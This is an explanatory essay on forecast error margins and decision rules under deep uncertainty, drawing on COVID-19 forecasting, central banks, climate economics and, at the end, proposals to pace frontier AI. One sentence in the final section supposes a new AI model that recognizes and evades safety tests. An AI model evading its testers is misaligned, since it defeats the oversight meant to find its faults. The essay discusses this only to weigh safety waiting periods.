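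The error margin on a measure's effect can be narrower than the margin on the forecast total with or without the measure, as long as the errors affect both forecasts alike and so cancel when one is subtracted from the other. With school closures, for example, errors about how people respond to the closure don't cancel, because they affect only the forecast with schools closed.

### The record of epidemic forecasts

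During the COVID-19 pandemic, US researchers collected forecasts from many teams before the results were known, which makes the forecasts a good record of error margins in a society-wide crisis. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub that predicted weekly deaths one to four weeks ahead, over 79 weeks from April 2020. The Hub asked teams to allow for every possible change in policy and behaviour, but most assumed a particular course of events.

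The Hub also combined the teams' forecasts into one. The combined forecast's 50% margins contained the result 53% of the time, and its 95% margins 90% of the time. Most single models did much worse. One model's 95% margins contained the result only 31% of the time, and its 50% margins 9% of the time.

Forecasts of cases were less reliable. Lopez and colleagues studied 9.7 million of them from 24 teams. When infections were growing quickly in the winter of 2020, and again in the Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the reported case counts fell within the 95% margins. No team's 50% margins contained more than 36% of the reported counts at the national, state or county level. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped posting the case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set, the reported counts fell outside the 95% margin in most places, even for forecasts made one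 week ahead.

The Scenario Modeling Hub looked further ahead, usually three months to a year. In each round, four to nine teams forecast the epidemic under the same four scenarios, which might combine high or low vaccine uptake with a more or less infectious variant. The stated 95% margin applied only if the scenario came true. According to *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023), unanticipated new variants invalidated the scenarios in half of the 14 published rounds, on average after 22 weeks.

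Howerton and colleagues therefore judged the models mainly on the weeks and scenarios that were closest to reality. The combined forecast's 95% margins contained the actual number of cases 79% of the time, compared with 40% for the typical single model. The table's last column shows how much wider each margin would have had to be to contain the actual number as often as it should, if the errors followed a normal distribution (a bell curve). Errors in epidemic forecasts don't follow it closely, so these figures are only a rough guide.

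| Forecast | Coverage of 95% margins | Widening needed |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, 1 to 4 weeks ahead, combined | 90% | 1.2 times |
| Deaths, 1 to 4 weeks ahead, worst single model | 31% | 4.9 times |
| Cases, 1 to 4 weeks ahead, in fast growth | Under 50% | More than 2.9 times |
| Cases, scenario forecasts, combined | 79% | 1.6 times |
| Cases, scenario forecasts, typical single model | 40% | 3.7 times |

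Combining models helps most when the method preserves their disagreement. Suppose one model forecasts 100 to 200 admissions and another forecasts 300 to 400. Averaging the two lower ends and the two upper ends gives 200 to 300, a range that is unlikely under both models. The Scenario Modeling Hub pooled the models' probabilities after removing the most extreme values. Here, that method would give a margin of roughly 100 to 400. This wider margin includes some of the model error that each team left out, but it can't include a mistake that all the teams share.

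### Economists and AI forecasters

In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, economists assign probabilities to ranges of outcomes, such as inflation between 2.5% and 2.9%. Sandy Campbell and Don Moore analysed 16,559 of these forecasts and found that the economists were 53% confident on average but right 23% of the time (*Professional forecasters can't forecast*, The Irish Times, 2024). Even when they were completely certain, they were right only about two thirds of the time.

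*Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, compares economists' squared errors on growth and inflation with the variance implied by their own probabilities. For forecasts one to two years ahead, the squared errors were two to four times that variance, so the margins should have been about 1.4 to 2 times as wide. If errors are normally distributed, 90% margins too narrow by that much would contain the result 59% to 76% of the time. For forecasts of less than a year, the economists were, if anything, too cautious. The evidence of overconfidence is weaker for inflation than for growth.

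Widening all of these economists' margins by the same factor would make the short-range ones worse. The economists also didn't always notice when forecasting had become harder. Their average uncertainty about the next year's growth doubled in 2020, but their uncertainty about inflation barely rose between 2020 and 2022, just before and during the surge in prices.

Forecasts of AI progress have a much shorter record. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and "superforecasters", people who had done very well in earlier forecasting contests, to predict AI's results on three sets of test questions and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The institute found in 2025 that superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of about 10%, and specialists about 25%. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the Olympiad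 by 2025, and it did so that July.

Other forecasts have overestimated progress. *AI 2027* included predictions for 2025, and when two of its writers checked them in early 2026, they estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario described. By contrast, METR's May 2026 result was close to what the median expert had just forecast for the end of the year.

The misses in both directions are a reason for wide margins on both sides of an AI forecast, but they don't show how wide the margins should be. The four questions from 2022 all depended on how fast AI in general would improve, so they are closer to one test of the forecasters than to four separate tests.

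### Setting the margin from past errors

The simplest way to include every source of error is to look at how wrong similar forecasts have been. Their errors already reflect bad inputs, gaps in the model, unexpected events and people's reactions, so a forecaster doesn't have to estimate each one separately.

The US Federal Reserve uses past forecast errors to set the margins around its policymakers' economic projections. For each forecast horizon, it calculates the root mean squared error of several government and private forecasters over the previous 20 years. If four past growth forecasts missed by 1, −2, 0.5 and 3 percentage points, the mean of the squares is about 3.6 and its square root is about 1.9. A growth forecast of 2% would then have a margin of 0.1% to 3.9%. The Fed says that such a margin has about a 70% chance of containing the result if future errors resemble past ones. If the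 errors are normally distributed, multiplying the 1.9 by 1.645 gives a 90% margin of −1.1% to 5.1%.

A rolling 20-year window can miss rare shocks. In 2019 it contained no pandemic severe enough to shut down much of the economy, and the margins grew only after COVID-19 had caused large errors. The Fed partly makes up for this by asking its policymakers whether current uncertainty is higher or lower than the 20-year average.

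The Forecast Hub's record supports the method. One of its models assumed that the latest week's deaths would continue, with a margin based on past weekly changes. Its 95% margins contained the actual number of deaths 88% of the time, a better result than nearly all the other models achieved. But Cramer and colleagues found that the combined forecast had 39% less error than this model, on a score that counts both the width of the margins and the misses. A margin based on past errors tends to be reliable even when the forecast is crude, but a better forecast can make it narrower.

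Forecasters can also use past errors to correct margins that are too narrow. Suppose a ministry has issued 20 forecasts with 90% margins of ±10, and only 12 of the results (60%) fell inside. A well-calibrated forecaster would do this badly in about one of every 2,400 sets of 20 forecasts, so bad luck is a poor explanation. If the errors are normally distributed, a 60% margin is ±0.84 standard deviations and a 90% margin is ±1.645. The ministry's margins therefore need to be about 1.95 times as wide, or roughly ±20.

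Twenty cases are too few to estimate this factor precisely. The ministry's true coverage could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%, which would put the factor between about 3.3 and 1.3 and the right margin between about ±33 and ±13. Without other evidence, ±20 is a reasonable choice, but the ministry should publish the record of 12 out of 20 beside it.

The factor also needs to be larger if very large errors are more common than a normal distribution predicts. If the errors follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed curve, the same record of 12 out of 20 gives a factor of 2.4, or ±24.

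If the ministry recorded the size of each error, it doesn't have to assume a shape for their distribution. It can rank the 20 errors by size, ignoring their signs, and use the 19th smallest as the new margin. If the next forecast is like the earlier ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it falls within the margin is at least 19 in 21, or about 90%. Using the largest of the 20 errors instead raises that chance to about 95%. A 99% margin would need at least 99 past cases.

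Widening the margin is the wrong correction if the errors are mostly on one side. If all eight misses were results above the margin, the ministry should first raise its forecasts. Alan Taylor, who helps set interest rates at the Bank of England, describes a one-sided run of errors there in *Central reservations* (2026). Between February 2025 and February 2026, the Bank repeatedly had to lower its inflation forecasts and raise its estimate of the economy's spare capacity.

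The 20 cases also have to be reasonably independent. Forecasts for 50 states in the same week of the same wave aren't 50 separate tests, because one unexpected variant can make them all wrong. The millions of forecasts in the pandemic record cover only a handful of waves, so they provide far fewer independent tests than their number suggests.

Past forecast errors don't reflect how people will respond to a measure that nobody has tried. A ministry can start with the errors of its ordinary forecasts, add those from forecasts of the most similar measures elsewhere, and then use judgement to widen the margin, including extra room for the chance that the model is entirely wrong. The US record suggests that errors of a factor of two to four are ordinary for a single model in a crisis, and a single model is often all a government has in the first weeks.

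### What the Bank of England did with its fan charts

The Bank of England used to publish its forecasts as fan charts, which showed the most likely path of inflation or growth surrounded by shaded bands for the range of other outcomes. The bands widened further into the future. In late 2022 UK inflation reached 11.1%, more than 8 points above the Bank's forecasts from mid-2021. The Bank then asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting.

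Bernanke's review appeared in April 2024. MNI's *Bernanke Review Tells BOE To Shift To Scenario Analysis*, a financial news report, quotes him as saying that the fan charts had "weak conceptual foundations" and should be dropped. He also said that the public paid them little attention, and recommended that the Bank use scenarios more. The Bank of England (2024) promised to act on all 12 of the review's recommendations.

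The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) attributes about half of the Bank's 2022 inflation forecast error to energy prices, which rose after Russia invaded Ukraine, and most of the rest to other global factors. It can't fully explain why inflation then stayed high. Over the past decade, the Bank's forecasts were at least as accurate as those of outside forecasters and several statistical models. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) also found the Bank's inflation forecasts accurate compared with common benchmarks, despite the large recent errors.

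The Bank's forecasts assume that energy prices and interest rates will follow the paths financial markets expect. Taylor argues that it is unfair to call a forecast a failure because those paths turned out differently, since nobody could have known. That is a fair way to judge the Bank's economists, but a household choosing a mortgage faces the actual inflation rate, whatever caused it. An error margin meant for the public therefore has to include errors in the energy price assumptions.

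In April 2026 the Bank went further and published three scenarios with no central forecast. Huw Pill, its chief economist, said in June that scenarios encourage each member of the rate-setting committee to focus on a personal view, which makes it harder to agree on a collective one (Cyprus Mail, *Bank of England economist critiques new forecasting strategy*, 2026). Former committee members defend scenarios as suited to very uncertain times (Central Banking, *BoE's scenarios are best way forward, say ex-MPC members*). Aikman and Barwell (2026) collected reactions to the review from academics and market economists, and list the end of the fan chart among the main themes.

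Taylor defends the fan chart because it at least showed that forecasts are fragile and that the risks can be greater on one side. Taylor thinks its faults came mostly from what went into it. The Bank sometimes misjudged the central forecast or the balance of risks, and it mixed statistics on past errors with the committee's own judgements.

Taylor has the better case on this point, because readers can check whether a 90% band was wrong, which they can't do with three scenarios that have no probabilities. The Bank could now build a better fan chart by using the errors in its evaluation report to set the width of the bands. It could then show any adjustment by the committee as a separate step.

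### Quantities that can be a thousand times larger than expected

Using past errors to set the margin works best if the largest past error is a fair guide to the largest future one. That may not be true for some quantities, such as deaths in epidemics.

Suppose that among outbreaks that kill at least 1,000 people, the chance of exceeding a given death toll falls tenfold each time that toll rises tenfold. The upper limit that contains 90% of these outbreaks is then 10,000 deaths, rising to 100,000 for 99% and a million for 99.9%. Such a distribution is called heavy-tailed. With a normal distribution, moving from a 90% to a 99.9% upper limit increases the distance from the average only about 2.4 times. The average is also useless for these outbreaks, because those with 1,000 to 10,000 deaths add about 2,300 to it and each further tenfold range adds the same amount, up to the size of the world's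 population.

In 2020, Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb estimated from 72 major historical epidemics that epidemic deaths have a tail about this heavy. With Yaneer Bar-Yam, they argued that a single-number forecast of such a quantity is close to meaningless, and that judging forecasters by whether their number came true is too. Twenty mild outbreaks are weak evidence about the next one if a single extreme outbreak can kill more people than all of them combined. In their view, governments should study how bad the extreme cases could be and act early to prevent them.

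John Ioannidis, Sally Cripps and Martin Tanner took the opposite side in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*. They described forecasts that were badly wrong, often because of poor data and untested assumptions, and warned that such forecasts can lead to harmful measures. In New York, officials expected to need as many as 140,000 hospital beds in the spring of 2020, but the number of COVID-19 patients in hospital peaked at about 19,000. Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner also objected that the 72 epidemics are a biased sample, because historians record the famous disasters and forget the thousands of outbreaks that died out early.

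This objection is right that leaving out small outbreaks makes a new outbreak look much more likely to become a disaster than it is. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the outbreaks that kill more than 1,000 people reaches a million deaths. If nine times as many outbreaks kill fewer than 1,000, the chance that a new outbreak reaches a million is 1 in 10,000. But the missing outbreaks don't change how deaths are distributed among the large ones, so they are no evidence that the tail is thin.

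The two sides are also partly talking about different forecasts. Before an outbreak, its final size could be almost anything, and the case for a heavy tail is strong. Once the outbreak is under way, next week's deaths depend mostly on infections that have already happened, which limits how much the number can vary. The combined forecast of deaths four weeks ahead did reasonably well, while forecasts over many months failed whenever a new variant arrived.

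A margin such as "10,000 deaths, plus or minus 8,000" is misleading for a heavy-tailed quantity because it leaves out the possibility of 100,000 deaths. A forecaster can do better by stating the margin as a factor, for example "between one-fifth and 20 times 10,000 deaths", along with the chance of passing thresholds such as 100,000 or a million. Coverage, the share of outcomes that fall within the margin, can't replace these figures because it is the same whether the misses are by a few hundred deaths or a million.

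### Whether officials need a single number

Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, has argued since 2011 against "incredible certitude", his term for exact forecasts of policies whose effects are uncertain. His best-known example is the US Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of proposed laws. In March 2010 it forecast, with no error margin, that the health care reform then before Congress would reduce the federal deficit by $138 billion over ten years. The forecast depended on how millions of people, employers and insurers would respond to a law unlike any before it, which is the problem Lucas described.

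Manski argues that stronger assumptions give a more precise answer but are less likely to be true. Under weak assumptions that most economists accept, the reform's effect could be anywhere from a large saving to a large cost. Getting a single figure requires further assumptions that few would defend individually, and readers don't see them. When two experts publish different exact figures, the public thinks they disagree, even though their error margins might have overlapped almost completely.

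Officials still have practical reasons for wanting one number. Budget rules compare a law's cost with a limit, and a range that spans the limit doesn't show whether the law meets it. Officials also have to add up the costs of hundreds of laws, which is easier with single figures. Politicians can quote whichever end of a range suits them, so a neutral office that publishes one figure may keep the debate more honest. Manski retells a story in which President Lyndon Johnson rejected a range that an economist offered him.

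These are good reasons to publish a number, but they don't justify leaving out the margin. The budget office can enter $138 billion in the accounts and print beside it how far its estimates of earlier laws have missed. If politicians quote only one end of a range, others can point to the other end, but nobody can tell from a single figure how uncertain it is. There is also some evidence that officials would lose little public trust by publishing margins. In experiments that Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published in 2020, including one with readers of the BBC News website, adding a numerical range to a figure reduced people's trust in it only slightly.

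Manski used to cite the Bank of England's fan charts as proof that a public body could publish its uncertainty. The Bank has since dropped the charts, which weakens that example, but it now publishes several paths for the economy rather than a single number. It leaves readers to decide how far to trust each one.

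## How should a decision be made when the margin is wide or cannot be trusted?

A government can decide without narrowing an honest error margin if every value inside it would lead to the same choice.

Suppose a ministry is considering a measure that will either work or backfire. It can introduce the measure everywhere at once, introduce it in stages, or do nothing. The table gives the gain or loss from each choice in millions of pounds.

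| Choice | If the measure works | If it backfires |
|---|---|---|
| Full rollout | 100 | −300 |
| Staged rollout | 60 | −40 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Staging does less good than a full rollout if the measure works, because most people get it later, but it also does less harm if the measure backfires, because the ministry can stop after the first stage.

### Three rules for one table

If p is the chance that the measure works, the expected values are

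full rollout: 100p − 300(1 − p) = 400p − 300

staged rollout: 60p − 40(1 − p) = 100p − 40.

Staging beats doing nothing if p is above 0.4, and a full rollout beats staging if p is above about 0.87. Suppose the ministry's advisers can say only that p is between 0.5 and 0.8. Staging is the best choice throughout that range, so a study that narrowed it to between 0.6 and 0.7 would be a waste of money for this decision.

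The advisers' range may be too narrow. If the ministry widens it by a factor of 1.95, the correction used earlier for a forecaster whose 90% margins caught only 60% of results, the range becomes about 0.36 to 0.94. Staging is no longer the best option across the whole range, but it is never far from the best. At 0.36 it loses 4 on average, while a full rollout loses 156. At 0.94 it earns 54, compared with 76 for a full rollout.

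The worst-case rule uses no probabilities. It compares the worst result of each choice and picks doing nothing, because 0 is better than −40 or −300. It would make the same choice even if the measure had a 99% chance of working, which makes sense only if a loss of 40 would ruin the ministry. A milder version, which fits people's bets on Ellsberg's urn, uses the worst probability in the range instead of the worst outcome. At that probability, p = 0.5, staging is worth 10, so this version picks staging.

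Another rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between an option's result and the best result available in the same circumstances. If the measure works, staging gains 60 and a full rollout gains 100, so staging has a regret of 40. If the measure backfires, staging loses 40 and doing nothing loses nothing, so staging again has a regret of 40. The largest regret is 300 for a full rollout and 100 for doing nothing, so this rule selects staging.

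One odd weakness of the regret rule is that its choice can change when somebody adds an option nobody wants. Suppose an adviser proposes a rival measure that earns 100 if the original measure would have backfired and loses 150 otherwise. Staging's largest regret rises to 140, because the ministry could now have earned 100 in the bad case instead of losing 40. Doing nothing has a regret of 100 either way, so the rule switches to doing nothing. The ministry would never choose the rival measure itself, whose regret of 250 is the second-largest on the list.

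### Taking a smaller step

Many policies can be applied more or less strongly. For example, a central bank can raise interest rates by a quarter of a point or by two points. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, examined how policymakers should act when they don't know exactly how strongly their measures will work. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), a paper from Australia's central bank, sets out the simplest version of Brainard's model. A policymaker chooses a setting i without knowing θ, the strength of the policy's effect. The outcome is θ·i plus random noise, and the loss is the square of the outcome's distance from the target.

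Suppose the target is 10, and θ has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Apart from the noise, the expected cost is

(i − 10)² + 0.25·i².

With a setting of 10, the policymaker hits the target on average, but the uncertainty about θ produces an expected loss of 25. With a setting of 8, the outcome falls 2 short on average, which adds 4 to the expected loss, and the uncertainty adds only 16. The total of 20 is the lowest any setting can achieve. If the standard deviation of θ were 1, the best setting would be 5.

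Uncertainty about the policy's effect calls for caution because it grows with the size of the step. The noise doesn't change which setting is best, because it adds the same loss at every setting.

Brainard also found that policymakers should generally use all their instruments, even if they have only one target. Suppose a second instrument has the same average effect and the same uncertainty, and its errors are independent of the first's. Setting each at about 4.4 reduces the expected loss from 20 to about 11, because the errors partly cancel. But if a mask rule and a limit on gatherings both depend on how willing people are to obey the government, they may fall short together.

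### Taking a bigger step

In Brainard's model, the policymaker knows that doing nothing will miss the target by 10. But often nobody knows how bad a problem will become if the government does nothing.

*Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters* (Söderström, 2002) showed that a central bank may need to respond more strongly if it doesn't know how persistent inflation is. This uncertainty is more damaging when inflation is higher, so reducing inflation quickly also reduces the uncertainty about its future path.

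A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose inflation is 4 points above target. The central bank can remove u points at once, at a cost of u² in lost output. Each year a share ρ of the remaining inflation, r = 4 − u, carries over into the next. If the bank takes no further action, the squared misses over all the years add up to r²/(1 − ρ²), so the total cost is

u² + r²/(1 − ρ²).

If the bank knows that ρ is 0.5, it should remove about 2.3 points. If ρ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, the average is still 0.5, but the bank should remove about 3 points, roughly a third more, in case inflation lingers.

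According to *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (2023), this result goes back to work by Craine in 1979, and several more complex models have since confirmed it. *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Inflation Persistence* (Brandao-Marques, Meeks and Nguyen, 2024) found that high uncertainty about wages, profits and prices in the euro area called for raising interest rates earlier. Isabel Schnabel of the European Central Bank made a similar case for forceful action in *Monetary policy and the Great Volatility* (2023), citing uncertainty about persistence, threats to central banks' credibility and the harm from acting too late.

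The two results are compatible. Söderström found that uncertainty about the model's other parameters weakens the best response, as Brainard's argument suggests. In a new epidemic, a health ministry faces both kinds of uncertainty. It doesn't know how well closing schools works, which is a reason to take a smaller step, or how fast the infection spreads, which is a reason to take a larger and earlier one. Which matters more depends on the numbers, so a ministry can't cite uncertainty as a reason for caution without saying what it is uncertain about.

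The same applies to the rollout table, where the result of doing nothing is always 0. If the underlying problem might grow and make that result −50, the worst-case rule would lead to staging, whose worst result is −40.

### Looking for the futures in which a plan fails

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed a method called robust decision making, which starts with a plan and looks for the futures in which it would fail. Planners usually forecast the future first and then choose a plan to suit it.

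Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, describes a simple example of this reasoning based on Boston's reservoirs. Analysts worked out which combinations of temperature and rainfall would stop the existing reservoirs from meeting the city's full demand for water in at least 95% of years. This divides the possible climates into "too dry" and "wet enough". Climate scientists then only have to estimate the chance of "too dry", which is much easier than forecasting the local climate in detail. The ministry in the rollout example can do the same with its threshold of 0.4.

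Groves and Lempert applied robust methods to a harder case, the water supply of California's South Coast region. They compared 24 strategies in 500 simulated futures up to 2030, varying 16 uncertain inputs such as population growth. They started with the strategy that looked best under the state's own projections and counted it as a failure in any future where another strategy beat it by more than a set amount. The gap between the two strategies is a form of regret.

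A search program then looked for simple descriptions of the futures in which the plan failed. It found two groups of futures, defined by only three of the 16 inputs. In "Rapid Growth" the region ran short of water, and in "Soft Landing" it had built more supply than it needed. Together the groups contained 75% of the failures, although the plan succeeded in nearly four in ten of the futures inside them. Planners can remember three inputs more easily than 16. They can also use the descriptions to improve the plan, for instance by adding projects to build only if the population grows quickly, and then run the test again.

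### Plans with triggers

In an adaptive plan, planners decide in advance what to monitor and what to do if a measurement crosses a set level. Helgeson describes one that Kwakkel and colleagues developed for Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport in 2010. A new runway would certainly increase noise, so the plan includes paying for insulation or compensation from the start. The Dutch airline KLM might move its main hub to Paris, so the airport attracts other airlines in advance. If emissions from planes using the airport rise by more than 10%, the airport raises landing fees for dirtier planes.

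Researchers devised the Schiphol plan as an illustration, but governments also use such plans. The UK Environment Agency's plan for protecting London from flooding, first published in 2012, sets out several possible sequences of flood defences up to 2100. The agency monitors sea levels and the condition of the defences, and revises the dates as it learns more. In its 2023 update, it brought the deadline for raising some defences upstream of the Thames Barrier forward by 15 years, to 2050.

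A good trigger for stopping a rollout has to distinguish harm from chance. Suppose the first stage covers 400 households, and a certain problem affects about 2% of households anyway but 5% if the measure backfires. The ministry should expect about 8 cases if the measure is harmless and 20 if it isn't. If the ministry stops at 14 cases, it will stop a harmless measure about 3% of the time and miss a harmful one about 6% of the time. Stopping at 11 would catch nearly every harmful measure but would also stop far more harmless ones.

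The trigger must also go off early enough. If the harm doubles every week and the ministry needs three weeks to stop the measure, the harm will grow eightfold before it stops. The ministry therefore has to set the trigger at no more than one-eighth of the harm it can tolerate. *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this reasoning to AI by proposing a limit on capabilities. The limit would be far enough below the danger level that even a skilled, well-funded team would need at least a set amount of time to get from one to the other. The post also says that regulators should be able to lower the limit quickly.

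### Do robust methods avoid probabilities?

Robust methods appeal to people who distrust probabilities, but choosing the scenarios can have the same effect as assigning probabilities. In the mid-2000s, 12 of the 15 scenarios in the US government's disaster planning involved terrorism. An official who bought the equipment useful in the most scenarios would have prepared mainly for terrorism, as if someone had assigned it a probability of 80%.

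Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), who report the terrorism figure in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, tried to avoid the same bias. They described four types of AI crisis, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack, using three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intended the harm. For each type, they looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight possible combinations. They then rated how useful various government capabilities would be in each scenario. They did not weight the scenarios, and they admit that the mix of scenarios therefore "becomes the implicit weighting". They say that adding weights would bring back the prediction problem that the method is meant to avoid.

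The smallest-regret and worst-case rules don't count scenarios, so adding copies of one makes no difference, but adding a new one can change which option they pick. Suppose somebody adds a scenario in which the first stage of the rollout sets off riots and costs 500. The smallest-regret rule would then pick doing nothing, even if the chance of riots were one in a billion. To prevent this, the ministry has to leave out scenarios that are too unlikely, which requires a judgement about probability. Robust decision making requires the same judgement when experts set the limits for each input. Helgeson points out that wider limits tend to make an input more important in the results.

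I think the objection is correct but doesn't rule out the method. Deciding whether a scenario is likely enough to include requires less knowledge than deciding whether its chance is 7% or 12%. Analysts can also remove a scenario and see whether the choice changes. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, most of the decision rules gave nearly the same ranking of capabilities, with coordination between institutions at or near the top. The order changed when the team counted only actions that could decide the outcome of a crisis, such as containing an AI system that is already in use. These results are preliminary because the team had rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, with at most two raters for each.

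### A hundred climate models

The choice of rule can make a difference of decades. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) applied the smallest-regret rule to 100 versions of the models that economists use to weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. The versions combine different projections of population and economic growth, two climate models, five estimates of that damage, and different assumptions about removing carbon dioxide from the air. The researchers worked out the best path of emissions cuts for each version, then tested every path in every version.

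The path with the smallest maximum regret ends net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. Its peak warming averages 2.2°C across versions and never exceeds 2.6°C. Across all 10,000 combinations of paths and versions, peak warming averages 2.6°C and reaches 5°C in the worst case. The path that maximizes average welfare, with every version weighted equally, ends net emissions nearly 30 years later.

Fast cuts do well because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much causes about four times as much regret on average as emitting 500 billion tonnes too little, and up to 15 times as much in the worst case. This result depends heavily on including versions in which warming permanently slows economic growth, which produce the largest regrets. Economists disagree about whether warming has that effect.

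Rennels and colleagues also looked for the path with the smallest average regret, and it too ends emissions in 2050. This is puzzling, because ranking choices by average regret should give the same order as ranking them by average payoff. In the rollout table, with equal weights, the average payoffs of staging, doing nothing and a full rollout are 10, 0 and −100, and their average regrets are 40, 50 and 150. Each pair adds up to 50, the average of the best payoffs. If regret in the climate study is simply lost welfare, the path with the smallest average regret should be close to the one with the highest average welfare, but it ends emissions 30 years earlier. Part of the gap probably comes from something other than the dislike of regret, such as the scale on which the study measures regret or the limited list of paths.

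Rennels and colleagues also acknowledge that their paths never change as people learn more. A real government could start with fast cuts and slow down if the damage turned out to be mild. It could also start slowly and speed up, though the carbon dioxide already emitted would stay in the air.

### Keeping the choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed whether to build on a piece of wild land. Building destroys the wilderness for good, while preserving it leaves the option to build later. They showed that if people will learn more about the land's value, they should count losing the chance to decide later against building now, even if they don't mind risk.

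Suppose the ministry puts the chance that its measure works at 0.9, which makes a full rollout worth 60 and staging worth 50. Suppose it can also wait a year for a trial that will show for certain whether the measure works. If the measure works, the delay reduces the gain from 100 to 90, and if it doesn't, the ministry drops it. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × 90 = 81, which is better than acting now, even though the ministry is 90% sure.

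The advantage of waiting comes entirely from what the ministry learns. If it waits a year without a trial and then introduces the measure anyway, the expected value is 51, less than if it had acted at once. If the trial detects only half of the bad cases, waiting is worth 66. If waiting reduced the gain to 60 instead of 90, it would be worth only 54 even with a perfect trial.

The trial's advantage also depends on how hard the measure is to undo. If the ministry could reverse a failed full rollout at a loss of 30 instead of 300, acting now would be worth 87 and the trial wouldn't be worth the wait. Money may therefore be better spent on making a measure reversible than on forecasting its effects. For example, the law could include an end date, or the old system could keep running alongside the new one.

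Often both options close off later choices. A country that burns coal for another 20 years can't take back the emissions, and a country that builds wind farms can't get all its money back if the climate turns out to be less sensitive than expected. In these cases, Arrow and Fisher's argument favours the option that is easier to correct, which is not always the one that changes least today.

### How much should a tiny chance of ruin count?

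Learning from mistakes doesn't work if a mistake is so bad that nobody can recover from it. The economists Martin Weitzman and William Nordhaus disagreed about how much such outcomes should count in climate policy.

In 2009 Weitzman argued that an expected-value calculation can break down if the chances of extreme outcomes fall too slowly as the outcomes get worse. Suppose an economist measures harm as 1 divided by the share of income people have left. Losing 90% of income then counts as 10, losing 99% as 100 and losing 99.9% as 1,000. Suppose also that warming has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the first loss, 1 in 10,000 the second and 1 in 100,000 the third, with the chance continuing to fall tenfold at each step. Every step adds 0.01 to the expected harm, so the total has no limit, and by this calculation society should be willing to pay almost anything to make the risk slightly smaller.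 If the chances fell a hundredfold at each step, the total would be only about 0.011.

Nordhaus replied that the argument applies only in the special case where the probability of a loss falls slowly as the loss gets larger, and harm grows without limit as income approaches zero. People accept small risks of death every day, so they don't seem to treat extreme losses as infinitely bad. Following the argument would also require almost unlimited spending to prevent every other conceivable catastrophe.

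The total in the example depends heavily on how harm is measured. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025), a review of climate-economy models, gives the settings Nordhaus used in DICE, the best known of these models. The 2007 version measured harm much as the example does. With the lower setting in the 2016 version, a tenfold fall in income multiplies the harm by only about 2.8, and the total in the example becomes finite. Nobody has good evidence on how much worse it is to lose 99.9% of income than 99%.

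Weitzman and Nordhaus also differed over less extreme warming. In DICE, 6°C of warming destroys about 8% of the world's output. According to Cai, Weitzman thought such estimates were implausibly low and suggested a steeper curve, in which 6°C destroys half of all output. His curve significantly raises the estimated damage from each tonne of carbon dioxide. Cai also reports a 2016 study of five irreversible changes, such as the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, each of which can make the others more or less likely. Including them raised the initial estimate of damage per tonne nearly eightfold.

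Weitzman seems right that unlikely outcomes can dominate the expected loss. Nordhaus also seems right that an infinite expected loss can't help anyone set a budget, particularly since someone can usually imagine the policy itself ending in disaster. Analysts can cap the loss, vary the cap, and publish how the recommended policy changes. If the recommendation changes a lot, the disagreement is really about where to set the cap.

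### Waiting before AI helps to build better AI

Governments now face a similar decision about AI. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow down so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In November he outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One of its five parts would bar companies, for perhaps 60 to 90 days, from using a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could make the wait much longer.

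This is a form of staging, because it delays the hardest-to-reverse use of a model while people look for faults. Amodei also favours something like a trigger. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes his idea of checkpoints, where a model that reaches a certain capability level can't advance further without evidence that it is safe.

As with the ministry's trial, waiting helps only to the extent that people learn or fix something in that time. Suppose a new model has a hidden fault, and testers have an even chance of finding it in any 45-day period. Their chance of finding it is about 19% within 14 days, about 60% within 60 days, and 75% within 90 days. If the model can recognize and evade the tests, a longer wait helps much less.

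Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It has also delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei says helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. This is some evidence that companies can use the time well, though the number doesn't show how serious the issues were.

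Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks the proposal is a good first step but far too small. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the 14-day wait by about two weeks. The six-week delay in training would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These are the middle values of very wide ranges, and the estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

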